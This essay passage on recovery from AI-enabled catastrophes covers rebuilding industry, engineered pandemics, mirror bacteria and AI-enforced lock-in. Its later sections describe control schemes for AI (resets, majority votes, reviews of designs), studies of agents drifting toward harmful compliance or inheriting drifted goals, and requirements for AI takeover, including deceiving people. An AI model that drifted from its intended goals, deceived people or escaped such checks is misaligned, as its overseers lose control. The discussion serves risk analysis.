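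Dartnell's *The Knowledge* shows how survivors could use each tool to make the next. They could fire clay bricks over wood, build a crude kiln with them, then use that kiln to make better bricks for a hotter one. In the 1980s a machinist built an entire metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. Survivors could also skip some steps by scavenging parts such as precise metal screw threads, which inventors first took 200 to 300 years to perfect. Seed vaults hold crops that breed true. With crop rotation, home-made fertilizer and simple machinery, one farm worker could support five other people, roughly the level Britain reached after its agricultural revolution.

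The world has about 2.6 million libraries. Rodriguez counts about 80,000 in countries that would probably stay out of a nuclear war and that have very dry regions, where books can last for centuries. A pathogen would not burn down any libraries. In humid places, people would have to keep recopying the books, so a lot would depend on how soon someone got a printing press working.

Societies have lost technologies before, though. Roman concrete structures stood in Europe for centuries, but Europeans didn't make much use of the material again until the 1800s. Islanders in what is now Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes. Small populations are especially at risk because most pupils end up slightly worse than their teacher, and a group needs many pupils before one of them is likely to do better. Rodriguez replies that neither the islanders nor the Romans had printed copies of their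 knowledge all over the world. She did find one case, Cold War missile technology, in which people wanted a technology and had the designs but still couldn't build it. This suggests that books would be enough for rebuilding ploughs, steam engines and generators, but not the most advanced equipment.

Countries that industrialized later show how much copying helps. The first countries to industrialize took about 500 years to go from preindustrial farming to a modern economy, while China cut the share of its workers in agriculture from about 80% to 25% in 50 years. But China could buy machines and hire experts from countries that already had industry. Survivors would have the instructions but no foreign suppliers, so they would probably industrialize faster than the first countries did but more slowly than China.

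### Coal, oil and charcoal

Survivors could not simply repeat Britain's route, because earlier generations have already burned much of the most accessible fuel. Rodriguez argues that enough remains. In 2018 the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of surface coal, twice Britain's output in 1850. This shows that large amounts of coal still lie close to the surface, although modern machines dug the mine's coal and survivors on other continents would need their own deposits.

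MacAskill worries about how long easily accessible coal will last. According to A Happier World's summary, the supply is disappearing rapidly, and industrializing without it would be extremely hard for 80 million people. There may still be enough coal for survivors of a catastrophe this decade, but much less for survivors of one a century from now.

According to a 2015 essay by Dartnell, summarised in Lall's *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?* (2015), most of the easily extracted oil is already gone. MacAskill (2022) cited the essay's conclusion that re-industrializing without fossil fuels would be difficult. The main problem is producing enough heat. In a passage reproduced in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?*, Dartnell explains that concentrated sunlight can raise steam but cannot easily reach the temperature of a blast furnace, which leaves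 "few good options but to burn stuff". The fuel could be charcoal, though, which Brazil still makes in large quantities.

Britain's history shows the limits of charcoal. BBC Science Focus' *What if the ancient Carboniferous forests hadn’t created the oil and gas* notes that wood was becoming scarce there in the sixteenth century, when the population was under 10 million, and that wood has half the energy density of coal. According to Pacific Standard's *Peak Wood Forges an Industrial Revolution*, England had plenty of iron ore by the start of the eighteenth century but too little charcoal to smelt it. Ironmasters overcame the shortage by switching to coke made from coal.

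After a mass die-off, survivors would have far more forest per person, and scrap metal would reduce the need to smelt ore, so charcoal could probably get industry started. It is much less clear whether charcoal could support industry near the modern scale.

Wiblin suggested that a second civilization might run on coal, fail to reinvent the electronics for solar and nuclear power, and overheat the planet. Rodriguez agreed that this was among the most plausible routes to stagnation. They also discussed a "double catastrophe" from MacAskill's book, in which a nuclear war or a biological attack strikes a world that has already warmed severely. Survivors would then be unable to remove the carbon from the atmosphere and, in many places, would have no air conditioning.

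### Would a rebuilt world be free?

Machines and buildings are of limited use without the institutions that go with them. The Long Now Foundation's *How hard would it be to restart civilization from scratch* quotes the remark that aqueducts and senate buildings "are worthless without a society around them". Researchers have studied the political half of premise 2 much less than the industrial half, but Haydn Belfield thinks it matters more. Belfield wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse*, a collection of studies of past societies, and stated its conclusion in a comment on A Happier World's summary. According to the chapter, extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though nobody can rule them out, but the ethical and political systems that dominate a recovered world might be much worse for future progress than today's.

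Rodriguez is more hopeful. She points out that institutions and norms often outlast tools, that many modern norms have religious origins, and that Western political institutions still resemble early Roman ones. But monarchy and slavery also lasted for millennia, so if old institutions tend to survive, bad ones will too.

In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) uses the word "Goliath" rather than "civilization" for societies in which some people dominate others to control energy and labour, and thinks their collapse was usually good for most people. One was Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi whose rulers practised human sacrifice. At its height, about a thousand years ago, it had 10,000 to 15,000 people. Once it became unstable, half of them left within fifty years, and eventually the whole region emptied. *The people's history of collapse* (Jehn, 2025), a sympathetic account of the book, adds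 that people grew taller and healthier after the Bronze Age empires fell.

Jehn concedes that the fall of Rome went badly for many people who depended on its trade. A commenter disputes how much we can learn from skeletons, quoting the historian behind ACOUP on a study of Roman remains. Health improved as the Roman population fell, probably because fewer people and less trade meant less disease, but diet and the other measures of well-being got worse. Wealthy Romans also tended to cremate their dead, so the skeletons may come mostly from the poor.

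Kemp's explanation of how domination begins is more useful for predicting what would follow a modern catastrophe. In Jehn's summary, domination requires resources that are easy to see, steal and store, people who can't easily leave, and weapons that a few can monopolize. Just after a mass die-off, land would be empty everywhere, and anyone who disliked a local strongman could leave. As the population grew back, grain farmers would fill the good land, and whoever had hoarded the surviving guns would be well placed to tax them. On this account, survivors might be fairly free at first and then lose that freedom in the centuries before industry returned. Jehn fears that a collapse could eventually produce a new global Goliath, and thinks the rise of the last one was probably the most violent thing people have ever done.

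Free societies would have some advantages, but they might be less able to defend themselves. Jehn cites studies in which more inclusive societies coped better with disasters. Jehn also notes that Chinese states that took less from their people often had weaker armies, which left them open to conquest.

Kemp and Belfield disagree about how likely permanent collapse is. According to a catalogue description of Kemp's *Goliath's curse*, a future collapse is likely to be "global, swift and irreversible", whereas Belfield thinks an unrecoverable collapse is unlikely. Kemp's case rests on modern weapons, a damaged climate and economies too interdependent to return easily to a simpler form. These are good reasons to expect a worse collapse than Rome's, but apart from the climate, they seem weaker reasons to think that nobody would rebuild over the following thousand years.

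The surviving knowledge that makes re-industrialization likely also weakens the argument that industry would bring freedom with it. According to that argument, if modern growth needs property rights, open markets and a culture that rewards invention, any society that industrialized would have at least some of the ingredients of a free society. This works best for a society that has to invent everything itself. Copying seems to require much less, and survivors with libraries would mostly be copying. Japan, for example, shut itself off for generations, then changed course when foreign warships arrived. Its unelected Meiji government sent people to Europe to study machines and bring some home to dismantle, and the country modernized extremely fast.

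Suppose that survivors have a 95% chance of rebuilding industry, and that the new industrial society has a 50% chance of being able to correct its course. The chance of full recovery would then be about 48%. The 50% is only an illustration, but nobody seems to have the evidence for a much better estimate. A society that was unfree at first might also become free later, as many modern autocracies have.

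### More than one collapse

A civilization that recovered would also regain the ability to destroy itself. A set of models posted on the Effective Altruism Forum accounts for this by representing history as movement between states. After a catastrophe, people may be struggling to survive, or living in a preindustrial or industrial society. Next comes a "time of perils", when they can build technology that could set civilization back or end it but do not yet have self-sustaining settlements beyond Earth. Success means becoming multiplanetary and finally interstellar, when the models treat civilization as secure.

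In the simplest version, the probability of each transition stays the same however many times civilization has collapsed. In a second version, the probabilities can change with each restart. A third divides the time of perils into years of progress, so that even an economic depression can do long-run harm by prolonging the danger.

A small example shows the logic. Suppose each attempt to get through the dangerous period succeeds with probability *s* and ends in permanent failure with probability *f*. Permanent failure includes extinction, lasting tyranny and a collapse from which nobody rebuilds. Otherwise civilization collapses, people rebuild and they try again. The probability *P* of eventual success is the chance of succeeding now plus the chance of getting another attempt that is just as good:

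P = s + (1 − s − f) × P, so P = s/(s + f)

If *s* is 30% and *f* is 10%, each attempt has a 60% chance of ending in a collapse that people recover from, and the probability of eventual success is 75%. After such a collapse, many people would have died and centuries would have passed, but the probability of eventual success would still be 75%. This probability depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*, so it is also 75% if *s* is 3% and *f* is 1%, even though civilization would then need 25 attempts on average.

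One planet's coal is unlikely to be enough for twenty-five attempts, and the result changes if restarts get harder. In the table, *f* stays at 10%, and collapse becomes more likely as success becomes less likely.

| How *s* changes with each restart | Eventual success, seen from the first attempt | Eventual success, after one collapse and rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 30% | 75% | 75% |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 71% | 68% |
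| Falls by half each time | 45% | 25% |
| Falls to zero | 30% | 0% |

If *s* halves each time, one collapse removes about 45% of the chance of eventual success. If only eventual success counts, that loss is just below the lower of the two thresholds that Greaves considers for an existential catastrophe, even though people have rebuilt. Someone who expects *s* to fall by only a tenth can still call the same collapse recoverable.

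Resource depletion is the most obvious reason restarts would get harder. The models' author suspects that coal and oil would be of little use after the first restart, and that phosphorus reserves might run out around the second or third. Rodriguez thinks phosphorus will last for centuries and expects enough fossil fuel for at least one more attempt, perhaps several. The type of catastrophe also matters, because a nuclear war destroys materials that later civilizations could have reused, while a pandemic leaves them in place. This is one reason to consider engineered pandemics recoverable. A slow recovery might even help, because over 10,000 years forests would regrow and excess carbon dioxide would leave the atmosphere.

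The models do not cover whether people's values would change after a catastrophe, and they include lasting totalitarian rule only as part of the average odds. In them, a tyranny that settled other star systems would count as a success. Testing premise 2 at its most demanding level requires *s* to mean getting through the dangerous period as a society that can still correct its course.

### Facing AI a second time

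A rebuilt civilization would have to develop AI again or agree never to do so. If it developed AI, it would again risk misaligned takeover and AI-enforced autocracy, either of which may be permanent. The misuse catastrophe would then have only delayed these risks. Whether the delay helped or hurt would depend on how the new civilization handled AI.

A rebuilt society might do better. Survivors of an attack made with AI would have strong reason to be careful, and the forum models' author thinks rebuilt societies might treat harmful technology more cautiously in general. They might also inherit any AI safety research that survived. In the worked example, if caution raised *s* from 30% to 40% in every later attempt and left *f* at 10%, the chance of eventual success after a collapse would rise from 75% to 80%.

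Survivors could also try to ban AI altogether. Wiblin and Rodriguez discussed the *Dune* novels, in which humans win a war against AI and outlaw computers but keep their spaceships. Rodriguez doubts that every group of survivors would reject all technology, and a ban on one technology seems easier to imagine. But the ban would have to hold everywhere for as long as anyone could build the machines, and a country that broke it might gain a decisive advantage over its neighbours. Japan gave up its isolation under similar military pressure.

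Survivors may also lose their caution about AI before they need it. Computers require a large industrial base, so AI would return long after ploughs and steam engines, perhaps dozens of generations after the attack. Kemp notes that the Native Americans of the area around Cahokia have no stories about the city. Books could preserve instructions for building AI after people stopped fearing it, and later engineers might move through the final stages faster than their predecessors did. If AGI had existed before the collapse, they might only need to get an old system running again.

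The survivors might also learn the wrong lesson and give their rulers sole control of AI. Amodei fears this kind of overreaction to terrorism, and it would do little to protect the survivors from a misaligned system.

How long recovery takes probably matters most. If half of humanity died and industry returned within a few decades, many people who remembered the attack would still be alive, some of the old laws and universities would remain, and the survivors might well handle AI more carefully than their predecessors. There would be little reason to expect such care if recovery took two thousand years. If Kemp is right about how states form, the builders of AI could easily be rival empires in an arms race by then.

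## Engineered pandemics and other misuse that might allow no recovery

Most of the evidence on survival and rebuilding concerns disasters that missed some people by chance and then ended, which let the survivors start to recover. An attacker who wanted to kill everyone would also try to reach the people such disasters miss. Some weapons might also keep killing long after the attack, and some attacks might leave many survivors under a government they could never remove.

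### Why an engineered pandemic is different

Disease alone rarely wipes out a species. Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, finds only one confirmed case among mammals, a rat on Christmas Island. Ord, whose estimates Thorstad criticizes, also thinks the natural risk is small, given how long humans have survived. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics and 1 in 30 for engineered ones, which is more than 300 times as high.

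The main reason to expect a gap is that a human designer could aim to kill every host. Natural selection favours germs that leave many descendants, and killing the last host doesn't help a germ do that. The designer could also release several agents, so that people who resist one might still die of another, and try to spread them to remote communities that other disasters spare. Defence is also harder than attack because, as Amodei points out, a pathogen spreads by itself, while governments have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment for huge numbers of people very quickly.

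Even someone who wanted to kill everyone would find it very hard to do. A very deadly outbreak would give people a strong reason to avoid each other, and some communities already have little contact with outsiders.

### When one cause reaches every group

In the earlier calculation with 800 separate groups, each had a 99% chance of dying out, and humanity's chance of extinction was still only about 1 in 3,000. That result required the groups' fates to be independent. Now add a probability *c* that a single cause reaches all 800 groups and kills them:

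P(extinction) = c + (1 − c) × 0.99⁸⁰⁰

| *c* | Probability of extinction | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | None |
| 0.1% | 0.13% | 4 times |
| 1% | 1.03% | 32 times |
| 10% | 10.03% | 311 times |

Even at 1%, the common cause accounts for nearly all of the risk, so having more groups no longer helps much. With 8,000 groups, the chance that they all die out independently is almost zero, but the probability of extinction stays at *c*.

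But an attack that misses even a few groups may fail to cause extinction. Suppose it misses 40 of 800 groups, or one in twenty. If each of those 40 has a 99% chance of dying out later, the chance that all of them do is 67%. If each has a 90% chance, the most that Rodriguez would assume for groups of 10,000, the chance that all of them die out is 1.5%. The size of *c* therefore depends mostly on the communities that are hardest to reach.

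### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), a report by the American policy research organisation RAND, examines how hard it would be to reach and kill every human. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

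They found no plausible way to do it with nuclear weapons. Even if an AI could launch all the world's 12,000 or more warheads, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland.

Ordinary warming would leave some places habitable, if only near the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the study, the RAND team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, but found it unclear what AI would contribute. Anyone attempting to release that much gas would have to hide enormous chemical production from international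 monitors, which is probably beyond any terrorist group.

The team could not determine whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, and could not rule it out. They thought designers could probably achieve nearly total lethality, but many communities would isolate themselves, so extinction would require somebody to find and kill the survivors. Vermeer goes slightly further in an essay, calling pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

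RAND's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the goal of doing so, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep going without human maintenance. The last requirement is especially hard to meet for a human attacker who uses AI. The attacker would have to survive the plague they released or leave behind machines to finish the work, and the team expected the infrastructure that AI now depends on to shut down once enough people had died. Robots that could maintain themselves and the power supply would remove this obstacle, and they would also make a takeover by misaligned AI easier.

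The difficulty of follow-up therefore supports the asymmetry claim. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, attacks the study but makes much the same point, arguing that an AI that already controlled the world could kill people by any method and take as long as it liked. The reply also criticizes the study for considering only three methods when a superintelligence might think of others. A commenter reasonably answered that the critics should describe another method.

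RAND's reassuring conclusion about nuclear war applies only to a single catastrophe. Its team warned that an attacker might combine several methods, none of which would have to kill everyone on its own. They also thought the risk of extinction could remain high even if a viable population survived, because a small, impoverished population would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

### The sceptics' case

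Thorstad objects that Ord hardly argues for the 1 in 30 estimate. Ord describes past plagues, laboratory escapes, weapons programmes and the spread of cheap biotechnology, but none of these comes close to an existential catastrophe. Ord accepts that civilization recovered from the medieval plagues. In a thousand-page study for the US government of laboratory work that makes pathogens more dangerous, the worst modelled case was 80 million deaths. The Soviet weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists, but an expert whom Thorstad quotes concluded that it never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle.

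Thorstad also disputes Ord's evidence that some groups want to destroy humanity. Ord's example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which carried out nerve gas attacks in the 1990s, but Thorstad says the cult did not have that goal. Researchers Thorstad cites expect any real bioterrorist to use a mediocre strain and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than in the usual scenarios.

This is a good case against Ord's estimate of 1 in 30. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that an argument for expecting extinction must explain why intervention, survival, adaptation and preservation would all fail. Ord's discussion, as Thorstad presents it, does not explain this. Even the biorisk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median estimate well below 1 in 30 for extinction by engineered pathogens. Ord's figure also includes unrecoverable collapse, but that can explain only a little of the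 gap if, as Belfield argues, such a collapse is unlikely.

Thorstad's evidence is weaker as proof that the risk is negligible. He says nobody expects 10,000 repeats of COVID-19 to include an existential catastrophe. A commenter replied that we should imagine 10,000 different pandemics, some of them much deadlier. Another reply was that Ord's estimate runs to 2100, and nobody can have data on what amateurs will be able to do with the biology of 2085. Defences will improve as well, so the risk could rise or fall. The Soviet record is also weak evidence about attackers who want everyone dead, because an army has no use for a weapon that kills its own side. As far as anyone knows, no competent organisation has ever tried to cause human extinction, which is comforting evidence that the motive is rare but means we know very little about what such an organisation could do.

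### How much AI helps

The evidence on AI and biological weapons has changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of existing studies, found that models at the time posed no immediate risk and that much of the research was speculative. In January 2026, Amodei reported measurements from mid-2025 in which Anthropic's models may have doubled or tripled the likelihood of success in several relevant areas. He thought that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of producing a biological weapon.

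Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They think many safety assessments create a false sense of security by assuming that an attacker needs tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up in a laboratory and rarely write down. One of their cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. Making explosives is a different skill from growing a virus, so the case is only indirect evidence. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* calls the evidence behind the gravest warnings limited, since nobody has yet used AI to carry out a biological attack of this kind. But AI has improved a great deal since mid-2025, and Anthropic's measurements probably understate what current models could do without safeguards.

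Amodei's deeper worry is that AI could give the ability to start a plague to people who have the motive but lack the skill or discipline. The few people who have that ability now mostly have long training, stable careers and a lot to lose. He concedes that many would-be attackers may not want to use biological weapons, because these could infect the attacker and take months of patient work, but he argues that the motive "only has to materialize once".

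These figures cover attacks that might kill millions, which matters because premise 1 is about the share of misuse catastrophes that would leave enough survivors. Suppose that one mass-casualty attack in 80 would kill everyone, which is roughly what the superforecasters' medians imply. If AI made survivable attacks ten times as likely, because many more people could attempt them, and unsurvivable attacks five times as likely, only about one attack in 160 would kill everyone. Premise 1 would then look safer, even though the danger of extinction had grown fivefold.

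### Mirror bacteria

Thorstad asked for arguments about how a biological extinction could happen. A year later, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) described a mechanism in more depth than anyone in the earlier debate had. Their *Science* article, *Confronting risks of mirror life*, warned against creating mirror bacteria, and a 299-page technical report accompanied it. The 38 authors included two Nobel laureates, and some of the authors had spent years working toward the technology, according to Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*.

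The danger comes from the reversed handedness of a mirror bacterium's molecules. Immune cells recognize and digest bacteria using molecules that fit together, so they might not notice a mirror bacterium or be able to destroy it. The predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check would have similar trouble. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* reproduces a passage in which the scientists could not rule out "pervasive lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans".

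Mirror bacteria might keep killing, which is the important difference for recovery. An epidemic that depends on human hosts fades when it runs out of them, and any group that has stayed hidden can then come out. Mirror bacteria might live and multiply in the environment, so a group that escaped at first could encounter them years later in its fields, its animals or its own members. Every group's chance of dying out would rise and stay high. Rodriguez's survivors have a grace period in which to learn how to farm, but farming would be much harder if the bacteria were also killing the crops.

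There are reasons to doubt the worst case. Antibodies can recognize some mirror-image amino acids, which a few ordinary bacteria carry in their outer coats. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* concludes from this that mammals would not be completely defenceless, although immune responses that need help from T cells would probably fail. Food that mirror bacteria could use is also fairly scarce in nature, though The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that they might spread anyway because few organisms would eat them. And "a substantial fraction" of species is less than all life on Earth, which is Amodei's worst case.

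Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. Adamala and colleagues thought it might take 10 to 30 years, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) gives the same range. Amodei thinks a sufficiently powerful AI might find a way much sooner and might help someone carry it out.

The warning has had some effect. According to ECOticias, a UNESCO bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two American funders have said they will not pay for work to make mirror organisms. Scientists have met in Paris and Manchester to discuss the risks, and the US National Academies held a workshop. The argument is now mostly about which research to restrict. Mirror-image molecules might make good medicines, and *Mirror Life* (2025) describes a debate in *Nature* over whether to restrict research on the molecules as well as on whole organisms. At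 one of the symposia in Japan described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, speakers were still discussing the benefits of making mirror life itself.

The scientists behind the warning believe that nobody is now trying to build mirror bacteria, but Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have declared a viable mirror cell as their goal. They argue that prevention has to come before the first organism exists, because containment may become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They want the United States to renounce mirror life unconditionally and to work openly with China, since secrecy could start a race to create it.

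Kalra and colleagues list three beliefs that might lead someone to create mirror bacteria: that the dangers are exaggerated, that the risks are controllable, or that mirror life would make a controllable weapon. A catastrophe caused by someone acting on either of the first two beliefs would be an accident. Only an attack would count as misuse, and an attacker who understood the science would know that the weapon might kill everyone on their own side too. So although mirror bacteria are good evidence that biology could produce a catastrophe with no recovery, it is much less clear that they make up a large share of the danger from misuse.

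### Attacks that keep coming

Survivors might also fail to recover because people keep attacking them. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* describes a "permanently vulnerable world" in which AI has made highly destructive weapons so cheap that small groups can always get them. In Martin's story about such a world, terrorists easily recruit skilled people, and severe attacks steadily destabilize society. Martin considers this kind of decay plausible but generally sees no obvious path from it to an existential catastrophe, except through the spread of dangerous weapons.

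A toy calculation shows how much the frequency of attacks matters. Suppose that survivors need 100 quiet years to rebuild, and that every attack sends them back to the beginning. If the probability of an attack is *a* each year, the average time until they complete a quiet century is

((1 − a)⁻¹⁰⁰ − 1) / a years

| Attacks, on average | Average time to complete 100 quiet years |
|---|---|
| One every 100 years | 170 years |
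| One every 50 years | 330 years |
| One every 20 years | 3,400 years |
| One every 10 years | 380,000 years |

Rare attacks only delay recovery, but if attacks come every decade, civilization practically never recovers, even though no single attack comes close to killing everyone.

The assumptions are harsh, because most attacks would destroy only part of what people had rebuilt, and attackers need laboratories and electricity too. Attacks should therefore become rarer as society gets poorer, unless old weapons or working AI systems survive the collapse. A more realistic danger is that society repeatedly recovers enough to make such attacks possible and then falls back. After a few of these collapses, people might accept almost any ruler who promised to end the cycle.

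### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A ruler could make that promise after a single attack. Martin describes surveillance that is "genuinely necessary" to stop people from misusing dangerous AI but then undergoes mission creep. A government starts by watching laboratories and suspicious purchases. The same system can read everyone's messages, and officials begin using it against smugglers, then protesters, then rival politicians. In another of Martin's scenarios, powerful groups exploit a rational fear of AI to win public support for a surveillance system that they also use to crush dissent.

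Governments sometimes give up emergency powers, as Britain did when it abolished its wartime identity cards in 1952. But the German government suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of 1933 and never restored them while the Nazis ruled. Emergency powers adopted after an AI-assisted plague would be especially likely to last. A war ends with a surrender, but once people know how to make such a weapon, the government can truthfully say that someone might do it again, and use that to justify keeping its powers.

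Martin rates a stable global totalitarian regime as low in plausibility, reasoning that totalitarian states are rare and that a modest rise in authoritarianism is more likely and less durable. Martin calls this rating a first intuition, and the researchers surveyed for the report had a median confidence of only 2 out of 7 in their own estimates. Martin also notes that the remedies conflict, since measures that stop terrorists can make surveillance worse. Some of the defences Amodei recommends avoid this conflict. Air purification, better protective equipment and faster vaccines would make an attack less deadly without anyone reading other people's messages.

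Even a small chance of permanent dictatorship would affect the comparison. If one in 80 catastrophes ends in extinction, as the superforecasters' estimates imply, and 5% of the rest lead to permanent dictatorship, the share with no recovery rises from about 1% to about 6%, and most of the unrecoverable cases are political. If the ratio is one in three, as the biorisk experts' estimates imply, the same assumption raises the share only from 33% to 37%, and most of the unrecoverable cases are still extinctions.

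The 5% figure is invented, and it depends on such a dictatorship being permanent. If AI-enforced autocracies usually fell eventually, most of this political exception would disappear, and so would much of the reason to fear autocracy more than mass killing.

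## How AI could keep a ruling order in place

Rulers have often wanted their order to outlast them, but they have always had to leave it to people with their own ideas. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) might end their dependence on other people. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any goal for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The institution would have to keep an exact record of its goal, have AI systems that continue to pursue it, and stop anyone else from interfering. The paper doesn't cover what would happen after a takeover by misaligned AI, but most of its reasoning applies whoever rules, so it bears on premise 3 as well as premise 4.

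### Storing the goal

A written constitution leaves a lot open, and later readers argue about what it means. Founders could instead store a mind, either a digital copy of a human brain or, more likely, an AI that understands what they wanted. Officials could then start it and ask about cases the founders had never considered. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

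A stored mind is a long string of bits, and cosmic rays or hardware faults occasionally flip one. The institution can keep several copies of every bit and reset them all to the majority value once a day. An error then lasts only if most copies of a bit flip on the same day. If each copy flips independently with a small probability *p* per day, the daily chance of a lasting error in any given bit is about 3*p*² with three copies and 10*p*³ with five.

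In an online discussion of the paper, Finnveden worked this out for a petabyte (a million gigabytes) stored for a billion years, taking *p* from a failure rate for computer memory.

| Copies of each bit | Daily chance of a lasting error, per bit | After a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | Only 0.4% of the bits have never flipped |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | About 2 million wrong bits |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

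Each extra pair of copies makes errors about 20 billion times rarer. Finnveden also adds backups at five sites to protect against earthquakes and careless staff. Even if each site had a 0.1% chance of losing its data on any given day, and staff took a day to replace it, there would be a 99.96% chance that at least one site always had the data. The whole scheme needs 25 times the original storage.

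Another participant, Trammell, asked whether an institution that used 96% of its storage for spare copies would lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files would need so many copies, such as the minds of the main decision-makers. That seems right, since storing a few petabytes would be a trivial expense for anyone who ruled the world.

The calculation resembles the one showing that Rodriguez's scattered survivors would be very hard to wipe out. Both have the same weak point, because they assume that failures are independent. Independence is fairly easy to arrange for stored data by putting the copies on different continents. The scheme also needs a working civilization to supply electricity and new hardware, because a hard drive left untouched for a billion years would probably lose its magnetism. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this part of their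 argument solid.

### Making AI loyal

A perfect record helps a ruler only if its AI systems follow it. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, a difficulty known as the alignment problem. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version because human-level AI would be enough to run it, so nobody would have to align a superintelligence. The institution could also ban competing systems, which would let it use slow and expensive methods to check its own. The AI's goals would only have to be close to the ruler's, since one imperfect handover to an AI might preserve those goals better than a long series of handovers from each human generation to the next.

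In the same online discussion, Michael Plant pointed out that people who worry about lock-in seem to assume that alignment will work, while people who worry about AI takeover assume that it will fail. Finnveden answered that a problem can be solvable in principle without anyone solving it in time. According to the paper, a failure of alignment would probably leave misaligned AI in power rather than let human politics carry on as before. An autocrat's failure to control AI would therefore not be reassuring, because it could lead to AI takeover, the other danger in the asymmetry claim.

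AI that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. Error correction protects data against accidental changes, but not against changes from learning, which happen when a computer is working properly. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, which new experiences can shift. The same may be true of AGI, in which case the institution would have no separate file containing the AI's goal to protect.

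Some current AI systems drift in this way. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models that kept notes on tasks they had completed and consulted them later. The tasks were all harmless and the models' weights (the numbers set by training) never changed, but every model became more likely to carry out harmful requests. In a web-browsing test, GPT-4o's rate rose from 37% to 50%. The notes covered how to complete tasks but not when to refuse them. Safety was still getting worse after more than 800 steps.

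Preserving an AI's weights perfectly is therefore not enough to preserve its behaviour. When the researchers left out the notes and padded the instructions to the same length, GPT-4o's rate was 38%, almost the same as at the start. This suggests that an institution could restore its AI's original behaviour by wiping its memory. It might have to do so often, because *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) found that a specific incident in an agent's memory can set off unsafe behaviour without any gradual decline for an inspector to notice.

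### Resets, votes and checks against the original

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose frequent resets as one of their main safeguards. The institution could reset an AI guard or clerk to a tested state every day. It could not do this with an AI engineer that had to study a problem for years, so copies that had spent much less time on the problem would review every design. These reviewers might not know whether a design was the best one, but they could block any that looked dangerous to the institution. For the most important decisions, the institution would start many copies of the original mind, give each a different summary of the facts, let them argue and take a majority vote.

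But the copies would need a briefing on what had happened since the founding, and that briefing could lead them astray. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told AI models to maximize profit in a simulated stock market while other messages urged them to cut emissions. All the models except the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, kept to the goal for 30 rounds. But several of them drifted too when they took over partway from a GPT-4o-mini that had already drifted. Across all the stock-market experiments, only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In one variant, the successors put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they had inherited. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may resist better. The experiment still shows why the institution would want to brief its judges in several ways, not only from the records of the officials they are judging.

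Voting among copies of an AI is very effective at removing random drift. If each copy has a 10% chance of misjudging a case, independently of the others, a panel of 11 will reach the wrong majority in about one case in 3,400. But if there is also a 1% chance that some argument misleads all the copies in the same way, the panel will be wrong slightly more than 1% of the time, and even a panel of a million would not get the error rate below 1%.

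Wei Dai raised this problem in the discussion with Finnveden. In Dai's example, a civilization wants to create as much pleasure as possible, and one of its AIs finds an argument that a new design would produce twice as much. The argument convinces the civilization's AIs because they all share a flaw in reasoning, and the new design actually produces something else. Finnveden broadly agreed that this could happen to a civilization that keeps thinking about its values. A civilization afraid of drift could give most of its AIs narrow jobs and let none of them do anything resembling ethics or philosophy, though Finnveden thought this was a bad idea. Dai doubted it would work, because new technology often raises philosophical questions about how to use it safely.

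Dai also argued that the losses from lock-in matter more than whether it is feasible. If the only reliable method of lock-in throws away 99% of the future's potential value, people who care about that value have little reason to use it, but a dictator who mainly wants to stay in power might not care.

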